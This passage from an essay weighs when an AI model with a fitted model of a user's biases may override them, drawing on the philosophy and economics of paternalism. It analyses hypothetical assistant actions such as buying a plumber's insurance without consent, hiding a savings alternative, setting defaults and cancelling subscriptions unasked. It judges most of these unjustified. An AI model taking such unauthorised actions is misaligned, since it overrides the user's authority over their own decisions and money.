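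This is a clear improvement for the insured user, but it doesn't always work. The economist Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that a utility function curved enough to explain caution over small stakes implies absurd caution over large ones. The last row of the table is an example. If someone refused the Sunday pitch and also bought ordinary insurance, no single curve would closely fit both choices, and the "closest" model would depend on which choice the assistant gave more weight. The assistant could instead ask the user how they want to handle risk. Thoma notes that asking arguably removes the need for paternalism.

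### The inner rational agent

Critics call the general approach preference purification. It assumes that a person has a consistent set of true preferences beneath their inconsistent choices, and that an expert can recover those preferences by removing the errors. In a 2018 book, Sugden argued that this approach treats each person as a rational agent inside a psychological shell that distorts what the agent wants.

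Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, sets out Sugden's case with the example of a cafeteria where customers tend to take whichever snack is at eye level. Sugden's explanation is that what people notice affects which features of the food they give most weight. This explains equally well why a customer takes the cake when it is at eye level and the fruit when the fruit is there. Assuming an inner agent who always wanted the fruit would add nothing to the explanation. Even a perfectly rational customer might vary in this way. If they want food that is cheap, healthy and tasty, and no snack is all three, their wishes may not determine a best choice.

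Expected utility theory can't identify the true preference either. It requires a person's choices to be consistent with one another, but many different sets of choices meet that requirement. If the market trader refuses the Sunday pitch when it is described as a possible loss and accepts it when it isn't, we can't use the theory to tell which answer shows the true preference. Sugden compares such pairs of descriptions to the drawing that can be seen as a vase or as two faces, where neither way of seeing it is correct.

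Sugden still allows some uses of the correction, calling them regularisation. A health service has to divide its budget consistently even if patients' answers are inconsistent, so it can turn those answers into a consistent scale without claiming to have found what anyone truly prefers. Someone who hands their savings to a financial adviser can reasonably expect the adviser to use a consistent model that reflects their attitude to risk, and an assistant managing a user's investments could do the same. But on Sugden's view, an assistant could tell the insured user only that it had applied a particular rule and that the rule gives a different answer from theirs, not that they would truly prefer to go without cover.

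### Setting aside only clear errors

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel developed a more modest approach in 2007 and 2009. The analyst first discards any choice that is clearly a mistake, then counts one option as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If a customer never takes liquorice, wherever it is on the counter, the analyst counts every other snack as better for them than liquorice. If they take chocolate on some days and a banana on others, depending on which is nearer, the analyst leaves the two unranked.

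Bernheim later gave a stricter account of mistakes. A choice is a mistake only if the person misunderstood the options in a way that conflicts with the information available to them, and would have chosen differently without the misunderstanding. Thoma gives the example of a vegetarian with a sweet tooth who avoids mince pies because they think the pies contain meat.

The framework's answer for the insured user would depend on the record of their choices. If they bought the cover because they misread the odds as 1 in 50, and would have refused it at 1 in 100, the assistant could disregard that purchase when judging what is better for them. If they bought it when an email began with the £10,000 loss but refused it when the email began with the premium, neither option would count as better. If they knew the odds and bought it every time, the cover would count as better for them, whatever the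 correction implied.

Sugden objected that this framework also relies on hidden preferences, though incomplete ones. Thoma's defence begins with a dilemma for anyone who appeals to such preferences. If they are real states of mind, then people who choose inconsistently are always acting against their own better judgement, which is hard to believe of someone reaching for the nearest snack. If they are only what the person would want under ideal conditions, they may not be the person's own. Someone who knew everything might not want to read, but we can't infer from this whether the actual person would benefit from a book now.

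Thoma avoids the dilemma by starting from people's desires for particular features, such as taste, health or low cost, which they weigh against each other when they choose. If someone always chooses the same option, that is good evidence that it serves their desires better overall. If their choices vary, their desires may not determine which option is better, or the analyst may lack the evidence to say which choice was wrong. Either way, the analyst has no good reason to overrule the person.

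The test for mistakes can be hard to apply because it depends on how the person understood the options. Sugden points out that in many experiments on probability weighting, people read the exact odds and still chose as if they had the odds wrong. The insured user may know the chance is 1% and give it extra weight anyway. An assistant can at least ask how likely the user thinks the loss is, as it could ask the trader about the weather. If the user says 1% and still wants the cover, the assistant has no misunderstanding to correct.

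Thoma ends with a doubt that applies to all of this. If respecting people means deferring to them even when they are wrong about what is good for them, it isn't obvious why we should stop deferring when they are wrong about how to get it.

### Whether people have settled ends

The evidence that people choose badly may also undermine the case for correcting them. Means paternalists cite experiments in which the wording or order of the options changes what people choose. But the same experiments suggest that people often work out their preferences while choosing. Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman argue that this leaves no earlier preferences to judge the choice against. Thoma replies that desires can serve as the standard instead.

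That works when a person's desires all favour one option, but a means paternalist usually has to know how the person would trade them off. Someone can sincerely want good health, good food and a full savings account without having a settled view about how much of one to give up for another. If asked in a calm moment, they will give an answer, but perhaps the one they think is expected. Imagining them fully informed and in control of themselves doesn't help either, because this exercise also has to start from some ranking of what they want.

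Some errors are clear without any such ranking. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a man who wants a gin and tonic and is about to drink petrol, believing it to be gin. An assistant should warn him. It has much less reason to be confident that someone who orders a dessert is making an error.

However, correcting only clear errors misses harm that builds up slowly. Suppose a user takes a £5 taxi home instead of walking on 200 evenings a year. No single ride is a mistake, but together they cost £1,000, which the user might have preferred to spend on a holiday. They never had the chance to choose between the two. An assistant could give them that choice by showing them the total, without assuming that they truly prefer the holiday.

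### Presuming that informed choices deserve respect

Sunstein (2020), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, tries to avoid these disputes with a working presumption that people know best what is good for them, as long as they have enough information and no serious bias is affecting the choice. To apply this, one can look at what people choose when they are well informed, when they attend to all the relevant features, and when they choose actively instead of accepting a default.

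An assistant can create some of these conditions itself. It could show the insured user the premium, the odds and the size of the loss together, then ask them to decide. If they still want the cover, the presumption favours letting them have it. But a developer who counted probability weighting as a bias could say that the presumption doesn't apply to this user, and we would still have to argue about whether to correct for it. The presumption is more useful for problems that can be recognised without first deciding what the person ought to want, such as a missed exit fee or a form they never opened.

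Bernheim would let others correct people's indirect judgements, which are about how to get what they want, but not their direct judgements, which are about what they want for its own sake. Sunstein argues that this protects very little. In Bernheim's example, Norma prefers apples to pears but picks the wrong box and gets a pear, which is clearly an error about means. But she probably prefers apples because of their taste or because she thinks they are healthy, and she could be wrong about that too. Almost everything we choose can be described as a means to a good life. A developer's promise that an assistant corrects only errors about means is therefore a weak safeguard unless the developer also specifies which ends the assistant takes as given.

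Sunstein also allows regulators to override the presumption, even for people's ends, if a choice would make their lives go badly, for example by risking an early death for little in return, but he urges great caution. An assistant that used this exception would no longer be practising means paternalism.

### When the user's values are changing

So far the user's goals have been unclear but stable. *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (Lang, 2025) considers what a personalised AI adviser should do when those goals change. The adviser in the paper keeps one model of the user as they are and another of the person they hope to become, and gives advice meant to bring the two closer. It can "drop anchor" by keeping to the values the user started with, or "chase the horizon" by adopting whatever values and aspirations the user has now.

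Lang imagines a lapsed vegetarian who asks whether to eat a meat dish offered by a generous host. The adviser brings up the user's hope of giving up meat again, and the user replies that this isn't who they want to be. The adviser may have misunderstood them from the start, they may have changed their mind, or they may still hold the old value and be disowning it because it is hard to live by. An adviser that always holds users to their earlier goals will resist real changes of mind, but one that always defers to what they say now will accept every excuse.

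If users are honest and know themselves well, their words can distinguish the first two cases: "I never wanted that" suggests a bad model, and "I no longer want that" suggests a change. But an excuse can take either form. Someone who resolved to give away most of their spare income might find it unbearable and conclude that the principle is too demanding. This could be a considered revision or an excuse, and Lang admits that the two may be almost impossible to tell apart through conversation.

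Lang proposes that the adviser and the user reason together. The adviser normally supports values the user has endorsed on reflection, but stays open to challenge. It can point out that a new value conflicts with an old one and ask what changed, and it asks for more explanation when the change is sudden and large. If the evidence remains unclear, it leaves its models unchanged for the time being. It does not veto the user's decisions. Lang also warns that users may believe what the adviser says about them and then change to match it.

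Lang reports no trial of this design. Its main weakness is the burden it puts on the user. Few people want to spend dinner defending a change in their values, and those who are tired or less articulate may give in to an adviser that keeps asking. It would help if the user could eat what they like without giving a reason, while the assistant waited for more evidence before updating its model of whether they have given up on vegetarianism.

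### Choices that transform the chooser

Some choices change the values a person would use to judge them. The philosopher L. A. Paul's best-known example is having a child. Before becoming a parent, a person can't know what it will be like for them, and becoming one may also change what they care about. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, argues that AI can't fill this gap, even if it draws correct conclusions from all existing data.

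It is hard for an assistant to predict how much a user would value parenthood from what other parents report, because people's utilities have no common scale. Doubling all of a parent's utilities and then adding 10 leaves the preferences they describe unchanged, so another person can't interpret a score of 70 unless they can match at least two points on their own scale to two on the parent's. Ratings from "extremely disliked" to "extremely liked" are easier to collect, but people may use the words differently, and liking is only part of what makes something valuable. Past behaviour is no better, because the people who chose to have children didn't know what it would be like either.

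More data about the user doesn't solve the problem. Earp and colleagues proposed in 2024 that a model trained on a patient's emails and posts could help predict which treatment they would want if they were unable to decide. Schwan suggested the same year that such a tool might even help justify overruling patients who can decide for themselves. Villiger replies that personal data only places someone in a narrower group, so the prediction is still about people like them. Watching a lot of baby videos, for example, predicts how a user would value parenthood only if the assistant assumes that people who watch such videos tend to enjoy being parents.

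Even if an assistant's predictions were perfect, data couldn't determine how much weight to give the values a user would hold after a decision. Suppose that having a child would be 10 points worse than not having one by a user's present values, but 30 points better by the values they would hold as a parent. If the assistant gives the later values a weight of k and the present ones 1 − k, the total is 30k − 10(1 − k) = 40k − 10, so it recommends having the child whenever k is above 0.25. Someone has to choose k, and Villiger notes that philosophers disagree about how.

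Villiger describes a related difficulty with choices between very different goods, such as becoming a doctor or a philosopher. Perhaps neither career is better, but they aren't exactly equal either, since a slightly higher salary in one wouldn't settle the choice. People can resolve such a choice by committing to one option and adopting the reasons for it as their own. They will then act as if they had preferred it all along, so an assistant that learns from their behaviour may mistake the commitment for an existing preference. It may then recommend that option the next time they face such a choice, even though they could still choose the other.

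An assistant can still help with these choices. It can explain what a medical degree costs, ask questions that help the user think, or report how parents in similar circumstances describe their lives, as long as it makes clear that these are other people's experiences. But it can't honestly offer a fitted estimate of how much this user will value being a parent.

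## Which responses are paternalistic

Most decisions people bring to an assistant are smaller than whether to have a child, and an assistant with a fitted model will sometimes have reason to think its user is getting one wrong. For example, a self-employed plumber keeps £6,000 worth of tools in a van without insurance, which would cost £300 a year. Each January for the last three years, the plumber told their assistant they would buy it next month, but they never did. From this and other choices, the assistant estimates that the cover is worth £350 to the plumber and that their present bias, β, is 0.7. These estimates would explain the delay in the same way as the unfiled travel expenses, because the plumber would always think it worthwhile to buy cover next month but never today.

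The assistant concludes that present bias has left the plumber underinsured. It could be wrong, since the plumber may have £8,000 in savings and may say "next month" mainly to end the conversation.

The assistant could respond in several ways. It could state the price, the terms and the local rate of van theft. It could mention that the plumber has planned to buy cover three times, and ask whether they still want it. When the plumber asks how to prepare for a theft, it could put insurance at the top of the list. It could arrange for the purchase to go through on Friday unless the plumber objects. It could leave out the main alternative, putting £25 a month into a savings account for new tools. Or it could buy the policy with the card it has on file.

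### Three accounts of paternalism

Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out three conditions for paternalism. One person treats another paternalistically if they interfere with the other's liberty or autonomy, without the other's consent, and only because they believe it will serve the other's welfare, interests or values. Consent can be missing even when nobody objects, so buying the policy while the plumber is asleep would count as acting without consent.

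Whether a response is paternalistic depends largely on what counts as interference. For Dworkin, the clear cases include threatening force, lying, imposing conditions and withholding information that someone has a right to. A nudge changes how people's options are presented in a way that predictably affects what they choose, without forbidding anything or significantly changing their economic incentives. Most nudges don't count as interference. Dworkin thinks that those who call nudging a kind of paternalism could call it "benevolence" instead without losing anything important.

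Fox (2019), *What's Special About the Insult of Paternalism?*, quotes in full Seana Shiffrin's influential definition of paternalism. On this definition, A acts paternalistically towards B if A aims to affect B or something B controls, substitutes A's judgement or action for B's, does this in a matter that is properly B's business, and does it because A thinks A's judgement or ability is in some way better. The definition doesn't require B to lose any liberty.

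Fox gives an example that makes this view attractive. Angus is trying to give up smoking, and his brother Malcolm expects him to fail. Every morning Malcolm buys all the cartons of Angus's favourite brand from the local shops. He violates none of Angus's rights and may well help him quit. It still looks paternalistic, because Malcolm doesn't trust Angus to manage and never discusses it with him.

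A fitted model makes the last part of Shiffrin's definition easier to check. People rarely write down that they think a friend has poor self-control, but an assistant that acts because β is 0.7 has a record of that judgement. Such a judgement is also part of Jonathan Quong's narrower definition, which counts an act as paternalistic if it aims at someone's good and comes from a negative judgement about their ability to look after it, assuming they have the relevant information. An assistant makes this judgement if it expects the plumber to put off the insurance despite knowing about the local thefts, but not if it thinks the plumber hasn't heard about them.

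Joel Feinberg distinguishes soft from hard paternalism by when each considers interference justified. A soft paternalist allows it only when people may not be acting voluntarily or may not know what they are doing, and accepts any choice that is voluntary and informed. In the usual example, from John Stuart Mill, a man is about to cross a damaged bridge and nobody nearby speaks his language. A soft paternalist would hold him back to find out whether he knows about the damage and let him cross if he does, while a hard paternalist would sometimes stop him even if he knows.

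This differs from means paternalism, which concerns whether a choice serves the person's goals. The plumber could voluntarily make a choice that defeats their own goals.

None of these philosophers discusses an assistant with a fitted model, but their accounts give fairly clear answers for most of the responses.

| Response | Paternalistic for Dworkin? | Paternalistic for Shiffrin? | Would a soft paternalist allow it? |
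|---|---|---|---|
| State the facts | No | No | Yes |
| Mention the pattern and ask | No | No, because the plumber still decides | Yes |
| Put insurance first | Usually not | Yes, if the reason is the plumber's bias | Probably, if the other options are easy to see |
| Buy on Friday unless the plumber objects | Only if the plumber could easily miss the notice | Yes | Only if the delay is not voluntary |
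| Leave out the savings account | Yes, if the plumber has a right to hear about it | Yes | No |
| Buy the policy | Yes | Yes | No, because the assistant could ask |

### Where the accounts disagree

Putting insurance first is the hardest case to classify. Every option is still available, so for Dworkin the order is normally harmless. But he considers an exception for nudges that people would reject if they learned about them, and that would then stop working. Such a nudge may limit a person's autonomy. A plumber who found out why insurance was always at the top might well be annoyed and start reading from the bottom. The definition in *Internal and External Paternalism* covers interference with a person's decision-making as well as their liberty, so it would apply to such a list more easily.

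For Shiffrin, whether the list is paternalistic depends on why the assistant chose its order. It is paternalistic if the assistant put insurance first to make up for the plumber's procrastination, but not if the assistant listed the options alphabetically, even though the plumber sees the same screen either way. We judge friends in the same way. In *Identity Threat*, Tina steers her friend Ursula towards the college that Tina thinks is better. Even if Tina is right, the choice becomes less fully Ursula's own, and Ursula has some reason to resent it.

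A common defence of nudges is that they are unavoidable. Sunstein points out in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics* that every website has a design, and that any design will nudge. The plumber's list likewise has to start with something, but the assistant doesn't have to base the order on an estimate of the plumber's weaknesses. It could sort by price, or ask the plumber what matters most.

The default raises a different problem. Dworkin reports the objection that defaults use a defect in people's thinking, their tendency to stick with whatever they are given, though he doubts that an ordinary opt-out, such as automatic enrolment in a pension, counts as manipulation. The objection applies especially to the plumber, who is likely to put off answering the notice too. The default would insure them by relying on the same procrastination it is meant to correct, and if they never saw the notice,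 they would pay £300 for insurance they had not agreed to.

Whether the assistant may leave out the savings account depends on what the plumber asked. If they asked for insurance quotes, the assistant may list only those. If they asked how to prepare for a theft, they have a strong claim to hear about savings, and the assistant should not hide that option.

The definitions differ on motive. If the developer earns a commission on the policy, the purchase is no longer *only* for the plumber's good, so Dworkin's definition strictly excludes it. Shiffrin's includes it because she does not require the paternalist to aim at the person's benefit. Fox thinks this makes her account too broad. It would also cover a philosopher who interrupts a colleague's muddled question at a conference and asks it properly, purely because she wants to hear the answer.

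Fox would reserve the word "paternalism" for people who act out of care for the particular person, which partly excuses them when they get it wrong. Fox contrasts them with an impartial utilitarian who interferes in people's lives to maximise total happiness without caring about any of them. An assistant trained to raise its users' average welfare looks more like the utilitarian than like Malcolm. If so, an unwanted purchase would simply be a failure of respect, and the assistant's developer could not claim the partial excuse we give a worried brother.

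For a soft paternalist, whether to intervene depends on whether the plumber is putting off the insurance voluntarily. The plumber knows the price and the risk, and nobody is forcing them. If a β of 0.7 were enough to make a choice involuntary, a soft paternalist could overrule a great many people on anything that involves paying now for a benefit later. Thaddeus Pope similarly argues that Feinberg stretched the definition of soft paternalism to justify what is really hard paternalism. The safer reading is that the pattern gives the assistant a reason to ask whether the plumber still wants the cover. Asking serves the same purpose as stopping the man at the bridge, but without physical force.

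### When paternalism is unjustified

A paternalistic response can be justified. *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) gives the example of two friends talking on an underground platform. One wants to go uptown but is so absorbed in the conversation that he or she steps onto the downtown train, and the other pulls them off.

London and Heidari think this is justified because it meets four conditions, and that paternalism is unjustified if it fails any of them. The helper knows what the person would choose if they were informed and thinking clearly. The person is unaware of a fact that would change their choice. There is no way to tell them in time. And the burden on them does not outweigh the risk of leaving them alone, as it would if the friend had injured them in the process.

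| Fault | Is it present in the plumber's case? |
|---|---|
| The helper has misjudged the person's goals and values | Perhaps, if the plumber would rather keep cash in hand than pay for cover |
| The person is acting on informed and considered values | Yes, if they have decided to rely on their savings |
| The helper could have given them the information they needed | Almost always, because the assistant can send a message |
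| The help is a greater burden than the risk of going without | Yes, if losing £300 today means missing the rent |

Because the assistant can talk to the plumber, it should not buy the policy without asking or hide the savings account. London and Heidari count filtering a person's information in this way as deception. The default is a closer call because it comes with a notice, but the plumber may never open it, so the notice is a poor substitute for a conversation.

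The four conditions for justified paternalism suit ignorance better than bias. The friend on the platform doesn't know which train they are boarding. The plumber may know everything about the policy and the thefts. If so, no missing fact explains the delay and the conditions aren't met, even though the delay may not reflect the plumber's considered values. But the plumber may not have noticed that they have made the same plan three years running, in which case the assistant should tell them.

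Buying the policy would be justified if a few facts were different. Suppose the plumber has insured the tools for years, the renewal will fail tonight because their card has expired, and they are in surgery until tomorrow. The assistant has good evidence that they want the insurance, they don't know about the card, and it can't reach them. If it pays with their other card and they can cancel within 14 days for a full refund, the burden on them is small. This is much closer to the train case than buying the policy because of a theory about their procrastination.

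### Nudges fitted to one person

An ordinary default treats everyone alike. In 2014 the legal scholars Ariel Porat and Lior Strahilevitz proposed using data about individuals to give people different default terms, for instance in consumer contracts or the rules for dividing an estate when someone leaves no will. Sunstein has also argued for personalised defaults. Stuart Mills, who studies nudging, distinguishes personalising the option a nudge favours from personalising the method it uses. An assistant could do both, by working out that the plumber needs insurance and that a deadline moves them more than a warning does.

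The best argument for personalising is that it spares people an intervention meant for someone else. Suppose 100 tradespeople are uninsured, of whom 30 keep putting insurance off and 70 have good reasons to go without. Enrolling everyone by default makes all 70 opt out or pay for cover they don't want. If an assistant classifies each person correctly 80% of the time, it enrols 24 of the procrastinators but only 14 of the other group, and leaves the remaining 56 in that group alone.

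But it is now harder for the 14 to object. When a company enrols everybody, its customers can discuss it with each other, journalists can write about it, and nobody needs to feel singled out. A default that appears on one plumber's phone because of that plumber's history looks like an ordinary part of the service.

A personalised nudge also relies on information the user may not have chosen to reveal. The plumber told the assistant about their plans so it could help with bookings and bills. They might not mind that it remembers those plans, but object strongly that it has used them to score their self-control.

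Disclosure would deal with some of this, though Dworkin shows that a nudge can be transparent to different degrees. People may see the arrangement, as when cafeteria customers see that the fruit is at eye level. They may also know its purpose, as with health warnings on cigarettes, or how it is supposed to work on them. For the plumber, the fullest disclosure would say that the purchase will go through on Friday because the plumber has put it off three times, and that people tend to leave such arrangements in place. This would be uncomfortable to read, but only this version lets the plumber reply that they have savings and weren't putting the purchase off.

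A study of end-of-life care that Dworkin cites found that a default worked just as well when people knew about it. Developers therefore have little reason to fear that disclosing a default will stop it from working. But disclosure may not protect users much, because people who know about a default still tend to go along with it.

Developers also can't rely on complaints to identify manipulative nudges. In experiments by Craig Fox and David Tannenbaum, people on the left supported nudges when the examples served liberal aims and opposed them when they served conservative ones, and people on the right did the reverse. A plumber who is glad to have been insured may see nothing wrong with the default, while one who wanted the £300 for something else may object to the same message.

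Sunstein notes that people who reject a nudge may have good reasons. An assistant should therefore treat a refusal as evidence that its estimate of the plumber's goals is wrong. If it instead treats each refusal as more procrastination and makes the next nudge stronger, the plumber can still say no, but each refusal will have less effect.

### A user who asks to be held to a plan

Consent matters because, on Dworkin's account, an act is paternalistic only if the person has not consented to it. Suppose the plumber reads the message about the pattern and says, "Buy the cover on 1 March, even if I tell you not to." On 1 March, the plumber tells the assistant not to buy it.

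London and Heidari accept some arrangements like this, including software that stops people sending messages while drunk and a program that someone sets up to block gift card purchases after a suspected scam call. They argue that the software is acceptable because the user starts the restriction to prevent a specific behaviour they can foresee, and because the restriction is limited in time and extent. The plumber's instruction meets all these conditions. It specifies one purchase, one price and one day, and it expressly covers the refusal.

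Some philosophers would go further and justify interference by what people *would* agree to. In Dworkin's example, we might agree to a law that forces us to wear seat belts because we know that we give too little weight to future benefits. A legislature may have to rely on hypothetical agreement because it can't ask every driver, but an assistant can ask its user.

The March refusal is still hard to interpret. It could be the impulse that the plumber foresaw in January, or the van's engine may have failed in February and cost them £1,500, so that they now need the money more than the cover. The plumber would say the same thing on 1 March in either case, because buying the cover looks like a loss that day. With the cover counted at 0.7 of its value, paying £300 for cover worth £350 comes to 0.7 × 350 − 300 = −£55. If the plumber has changed their mind and now values the cover at £250, it comes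 to 0.7 × 250 − 300 = −£125.

An earlier cancellation deadline can distinguish a plumber who only has present bias from one who has changed their mind. If the plumber can cancel freely until the end of 28 February, both the payment and the benefit are still in the future when they decide. The plumber who only has present bias values the purchase at 0.7 × (350 − 300) = +£35 and keeps it. The one who has changed their mind values it at 0.7 × (250 − 300) = −£35 and cancels. The assistant has to overrule the plumber only on 1 March, and only because they asked it to.

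This assumes that a day's notice is enough to remove the pull of the money, which may not be true of everyone. It also fails if the engine breaks down on the morning of 1 March, so the plumber should be able to cancel at any time by saying that something has happened, without having to prove it. A determined procrastinator could abuse this, but only by lying to their own assistant, and many people would rather pay the £300.

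A commitment can also last too long. Mill thought that nobody should be able to sell themselves into slavery, because they would be using their freedom to destroy it. The plumber's instruction never to listen to them about insurance again is a very small step in that direction, so an assistant could reasonably ask them to renew it each year.

### How people choose for others

Paternalism may come from people as well as from the assistant's estimate, the main focus so far. People decide which choices an assistant should treat as mistakes, and experiments show that well-meaning people often impose their own tastes.

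In *What Motivates Paternalism?*, Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020) had 303 people at a laboratory in Cologne decide which options a stranger could choose from. One menu had three options: €15 in six months; €3 today and €10 in six months; or €5 today and €1 in six months. Participants could remove none, one or two of these. They could also write to the stranger or mark an option as a bad idea, so they could express an opinion without removing anything. Their own pay did not depend on what they removed.

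Participants removed the least patient option 33% of the time, the middle one 12% and the most patient one 5%. About 38% never removed anything. When participants imposed a restriction, they said it made the stranger better off in 65% of cases and worse off in 26%.

Participants in the experiment by Ambuehl and colleagues seem to have restricted strangers' choices because they disapproved of impatience, rather than to protect strangers from present bias. The researchers delayed all the payments on some menus by a week, which removed the temptation of immediate money. If participants had been guarding against present bias, they should have restricted strangers less under the delay. They chose more patiently for themselves and expected strangers to do the same, yet they restricted strangers at least as much as they did without the delay. Similarly, a developer who dislikes people discounting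 the future steeply but consistently could easily describe restricting them as a correction for present bias.

Participants also used their own patience as the standard for others. Among those who ever removed options, the most patient let strangers take about €1 less today than the least patient did, out of a possible difference of €5. Participants assumed that strangers would choose much as they would themselves, so they misjudged the effects of their restrictions. Of the most patient quarter, 29.5% underestimated how many people their restrictions would affect, compared with 9% of the least patient quarter.

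Participants imposed more patience on strangers who said they were impatient and often regretted their decisions than on strangers who said they were impatient and happy with it. An assistant can find out which description fits the plumber by asking one question.

*Knowledge and Freedom* (Grossmann, 2024) varied how much a stranger knew when choosing between a safe sum and a lottery with a 20% chance of paying nothing. Participants could impose either option on the stranger. In the first experiment, with 300 students, participants intervened less the more often the stranger had seen the lottery played. In the second, with 600 students, they intervened 22% of the time when the stranger did not know the odds and 8% when the stranger did. This pattern is close to the soft paternalist's position and suggests that many people hold a similar view.

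But when the stranger was equally likely to be informed or uninformed, participants intervened 31% of the time, more often than in either of the other cases. Grossmann can only speculate about the reason. The result matters for assistants because they are usually unsure what their users already know.

Participants who intervened again drew on their own preferences. When deciding for an uninformed stranger, those who would have taken the safe sum themselves were 26 percentage points more likely to impose it. In another round, Grossmann told participants which option the stranger would have chosen with full information, which influenced their decisions but didn't fully determine them. When both the participant and the stranger preferred the safe sum, 80% of those who intervened imposed it. When both preferred the lottery, only 52% imposed it, although this figure comes from just 23 people.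 Some participants apparently thought the safe option was the proper choice for somebody else, whatever either of them wanted. Developers may approve of an assistant that recommends insurance for a similar reason.

Participants could also decide whether to tell a stranger the odds, and about 80% did. Among the 290 who could both inform and intervene, 6% of those who gave the information went on to impose an option, compared with 24% of those who withheld it. Grossmann estimates that roughly 3% of people withhold information from others and then use that lack of information as grounds to intervene. Even one developer with this habit could build it into a product for millions of users.

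Both experiments used small sums, and Grossmann's participants were mostly students. Participants in both removed or imposed options instead of reordering them. Outside the laboratory tasks, Ambuehl and colleagues found a similar pattern in views on policy, with lighter drinkers giving more support to higher alcohol taxes in another jurisdiction.

### Who should set the limits

These results are a good argument against letting developers alone decide how far an assistant may push. A team of careful savers would probably set the threshold for underinsurance by their own standards and underestimate how many users it affected.

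*Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk et al.) proposes that governments set outer limits on personalisation, companies set narrower ones for their products, and users adapt the assistant within those limits. This division makes sense for fitted models if each party does what it is best placed to do. A legislature can forbid hidden commissions. A company can promise that its assistant will never conceal a relevant alternative, and outsiders could test whether it does. Only the plumber can say whether they want reminders, a default or an automatic purchase, and for which parts of their life.

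Most users won't change these settings, so the initial ones should do little harm to a user who never looks at them. Stating the facts, mentioning the pattern and asking meet this standard, because the plumber will correct any misreading in the next reply. The assistant should set defaults or make purchases only if the user has deliberately allowed it, with a limit on the amount and an end date. How sure the assistant must be before it mentions a pattern is a separate question.

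Users should also give this permission themselves, in words. If an assistant instead infers from the plumber's history that they would be grateful for a push, it uses the same fitted model to decide both that the plumber is making a mistake and that it may overrule them. The inference might often be right, but an error in the model would corrupt both judgments.

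## How sure the assistant must be before it acts

A user still pays for a streaming service they haven't opened for four months. The assistant that manages their subscriptions has estimated from their other bills that they tend to put off cancelling things, and it puts the chance that they would be glad to lose this one at 90%. If so, cancelling now would save them the £20 they would otherwise pay before cancelling it themselves. But they may be holding on to an old discounted price, or keeping the service for a niece who visits every summer, and then cancelling would leave them the equivalent of £60 worse off. Asking them first would also take some of their attention, perhaps £3 worth.

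### When a question is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that the user would endorse the action, G the gain if they would, L the loss if they wouldn't, and c the cost of asking. Then

Value of acting = pG − (1 − p)L

Value of asking = pG − c

Asking reduces the user's gain by c but avoids the risk of losing L, because the assistant goes ahead only if the user agrees. Asking is therefore better than acting whenever (1 − p)L is greater than c. For the subscription, acting is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 60 = £12 and asking is worth 0.9 × 20 − 3 = £15, so the assistant should ask. If p is above 0.95, acting is better because the expected loss from a wrong cancellation is less than £3. If p is below 0.15, asking isn't worthwhile because the expected gain is less than £3.

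| Chance that the user would endorse cancelling | Do nothing | Ask | Act | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | £0 | −£1 | −£52 | Do nothing |
| 0.50 | £0 | £7 | −£20 | Ask |
| 0.90 | £0 | £15 | £12 | Ask |
| 0.98 | £0 | £16.60 | £18.40 | Act |

The rule depends on an accurate estimate of p. If the assistant estimates p at 0.97 but the true value is 0.85, it would cancel, for an average gain of £8, when asking would have gained £14.

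Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes a rule of this kind, used in the late 1990s in LookOut, a Microsoft program that read the email its user had open. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something, and used it to choose between doing nothing, asking, and opening the calendar and filling in an appointment. The two thresholds between these responses depend on the circumstances. An unwanted calendar window is more annoying to someone who is concentrating on another task, so the program should be surer before it opens one. If questions are burdensome enough, asking is never the best choice. For the subscription, this happens once c exceeds £15, and the assistant should then cancel if p is above 0.75 and otherwise do nothing.

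Gori, Nioche and colleagues (2026), in *A decision-theoretic representation of assistive interfaces*, call Horvitz's rule myopic because it counts only immediate gains and losses. They model the user and the assistant as two decision makers who take turns, so a question can have benefits several steps later. Suppose p is 0.97. The expected loss from cancelling without asking is £1.80, which is less than the £3 cost of a question. But if the same answer would also settle what to do about a second, similar subscription, asking avoids an expected loss of £3.60 and is worthwhile. The assistant in such a model can also recognise that a user is doing something mainly to teach it, such as cancelling one service by hand to show which kind they don't want.

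### The wrong of deciding for someone

So far, asking matters only because it prevents bad outcomes. If the assistant cancels without asking and the user is pleased, the rule counts no loss at all. Many people would say that the user has still lost something, because the decision was theirs to make. We can write this as a cost, w, that arises whenever the assistant decides without the person, even if it decides correctly:

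Value of acting = pG − (1 − p)L − w

The assistant should now ask whenever (1 − p)L + w is greater than c. To cancel the subscription without asking, it needs p to be above 0.967 if w is £1, or above 0.983 if w is £2. If w is at least £3, the cost of the question, the assistant asks however confident it is.

Disputes about paternalism are partly disputes about the size of w. Someone who cares only about how well people's lives go will set w at zero and let the assistant cancel once it is 95% sure. On Shiffrin's account, putting the assistant's judgement in place of the user's is objectionable even when the user ends up better off, which suggests a substantial w. Sunstein notes that people who favour nudges may support bans and mandates, as with seat belts or trans fats, if the evidence of harm is very strong. That position makes sense if w is large but can be outweighed. Sarah Conly and others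 defend coercive paternalism more broadly. They may set w lower, or they may be more confident that people are making mistakes.

Two developers who disagree about p can collect more data, but if they agree that p is 0.97 and still disagree about cancelling, no data about the user will settle the disagreement.

The user can settle part of it, though. Someone who has told their assistant to cancel anything they haven't used for three months has already made the decision, so w is close to zero for those subscriptions. The same person might set w very high for a monthly donation to their old school, even if they never read the school's newsletter. The assistant shouldn't infer a single w for a user from how they handle streaming services.

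### How a belief in user error erodes deference

In the asking rule, p is the chance that the user would endorse the action, so the user's answer is right by definition. An assistant that instead aims at the user's good, as its fitted model describes it, may expect the user to give the wrong answer.

Suppose the assistant could move some of a user's savings into a one-year account. If they don't need the money this year, they gain £40 in interest, and if they do, they lose £40 in penalties. The assistant thinks there is a 70% chance that they won't need it. Moving the money without asking is worth 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 40 = £16. The user knows more about the year ahead, such as whether the car is about to fail its inspection, but they judge the question wrongly at a rate ε. If the assistant leaves the decision to them and asking costs nothing, the result is worth

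0.7 × 40 × (1 − ε) − 0.3 × 40 × ε = 28 − 40ε

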